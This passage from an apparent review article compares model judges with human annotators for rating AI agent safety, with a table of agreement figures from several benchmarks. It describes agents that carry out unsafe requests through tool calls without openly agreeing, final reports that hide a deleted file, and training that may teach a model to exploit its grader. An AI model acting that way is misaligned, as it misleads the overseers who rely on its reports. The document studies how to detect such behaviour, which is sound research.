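| Risks when agents create and reuse tools | *Your Agent May Misevolve* | 25 cases for each of two models | Kappa of 0.72 and 0.82 |
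| Tool calls in "covert-malicious" cases | *AgentBoundary* | Part of 540 annotated sets of cases | 93.1%, within one point |
| Tool calls in "harmful-source" cases | *AgentBoundary* | Part of 540 annotated sets of cases | 99.4%, within one point |
| Severity of harm in reasoning | *Chain of Risk* | 80 samples across both stages | 84.7%, exact score from 1 to 5 |
| Severity of harm in final answers | *Chain of Risk* | 80 samples across both stages | 86.7%, exact score from 1 to 5 |

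These figures are high, but they aren't directly comparable. Agreement within one point is a lenient standard on a four-point scale. A judge that always answered 2 would agree with a person who answered 1, 2 or 3, and would disagree only on the most dangerous cases. Simple percentages can also mislead. If 3 responses in 100 are harmful, a judge that calls everything safe agrees with people 97% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The two kappas in the table are good, but they are rough estimates because each is based on only 25 cases.

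Human annotators also disagree with each other, and how often depends on what they are judging. In *AgentBoundary*, annotators gave the same score for tool-call risk 91.5% of the time but for helpfulness only 49.6% of the time. Two annotators for *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that carry out long plans on a computer, agreed on 210 of 216 records (97%) when each case came with its own safety criterion. Agreement in *Safe RLHF* was far lower, at 67%, but its crowdworkers had to rank answers, which is harder than the yes-or-no verdicts the *LPS-Bench* experts gave. Specific criteria probably help model judges too. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) gives its judge notes on what would be harmful in each task. For pop-up window attacks, it instead uses a program that checks where the agent clicked.

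### Do judges miss what the agents miss?

The main arguments for model judges are scale and consistency. A model can rate every episode in a training run without fatigue, and a team can change its instructions in an afternoon. Human annotators also have biases. Some of Mu and colleagues' annotators preferred answers about self-harm that gave an American hotline number, which wouldn't help users in other countries.

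The main objection is that the judge and the agent are often similar models with similar training, so the judge may miss the same harms as the agent. A consistent judge then makes over-optimisation easier, because it misses those harms in every episode. Agreement between judges doesn't help if they all miss the same harms. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), four model judges mostly agreed with one another more than 85% of the time, but they agreed with a program that detects dangerous tool calls only 81% to 85% of the time. In one group of scenarios, the program usually found more danger than the judges did, possibly because the agents made dangerous calls while carrying out decisions that seemed harmless.

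*OpenAgentSafety* (2025) found the same weakness by comparing model judges with two experts, who agreed with each other 94% of the time. The judges often missed cases in which an agent used its tools to carry out an unsafe request without ever saying yes to it. They also treated a failed login or a tool error as a failed task when the agent had still reached a point where it could do harm.

Training a model against a grader doesn't always teach it to exploit the grader, though. If a model trained with rule-based rewards had learned to do this, the grader should rate it more favourably, relative to a model trained on human labels, than independent tools do. On 790 unsafe prompts from real users, the grader put the rule-trained model 3.8 percentage points behind the human-trained one. Two other safety classifiers put it 3.1 and 3.6 points behind, so the grader was no more favourable than they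 were. This is reassuring for narrow rules about text, but it is weak evidence about agents with tools, whose mistakes are harder to see in what they write.

The most convincing reply to the objection is to have the model judge decide less. As in *ClashBench*, a program can check for damage directly, and the judge can handle the questions that need interpretation, using criteria written for the case. People can then audit the judge on a small random sample of the trained agent's episodes. They need to see the agent's tool calls as well as its messages, because a person who reads only a polite final report will miss the deleted file, just as the judge did.
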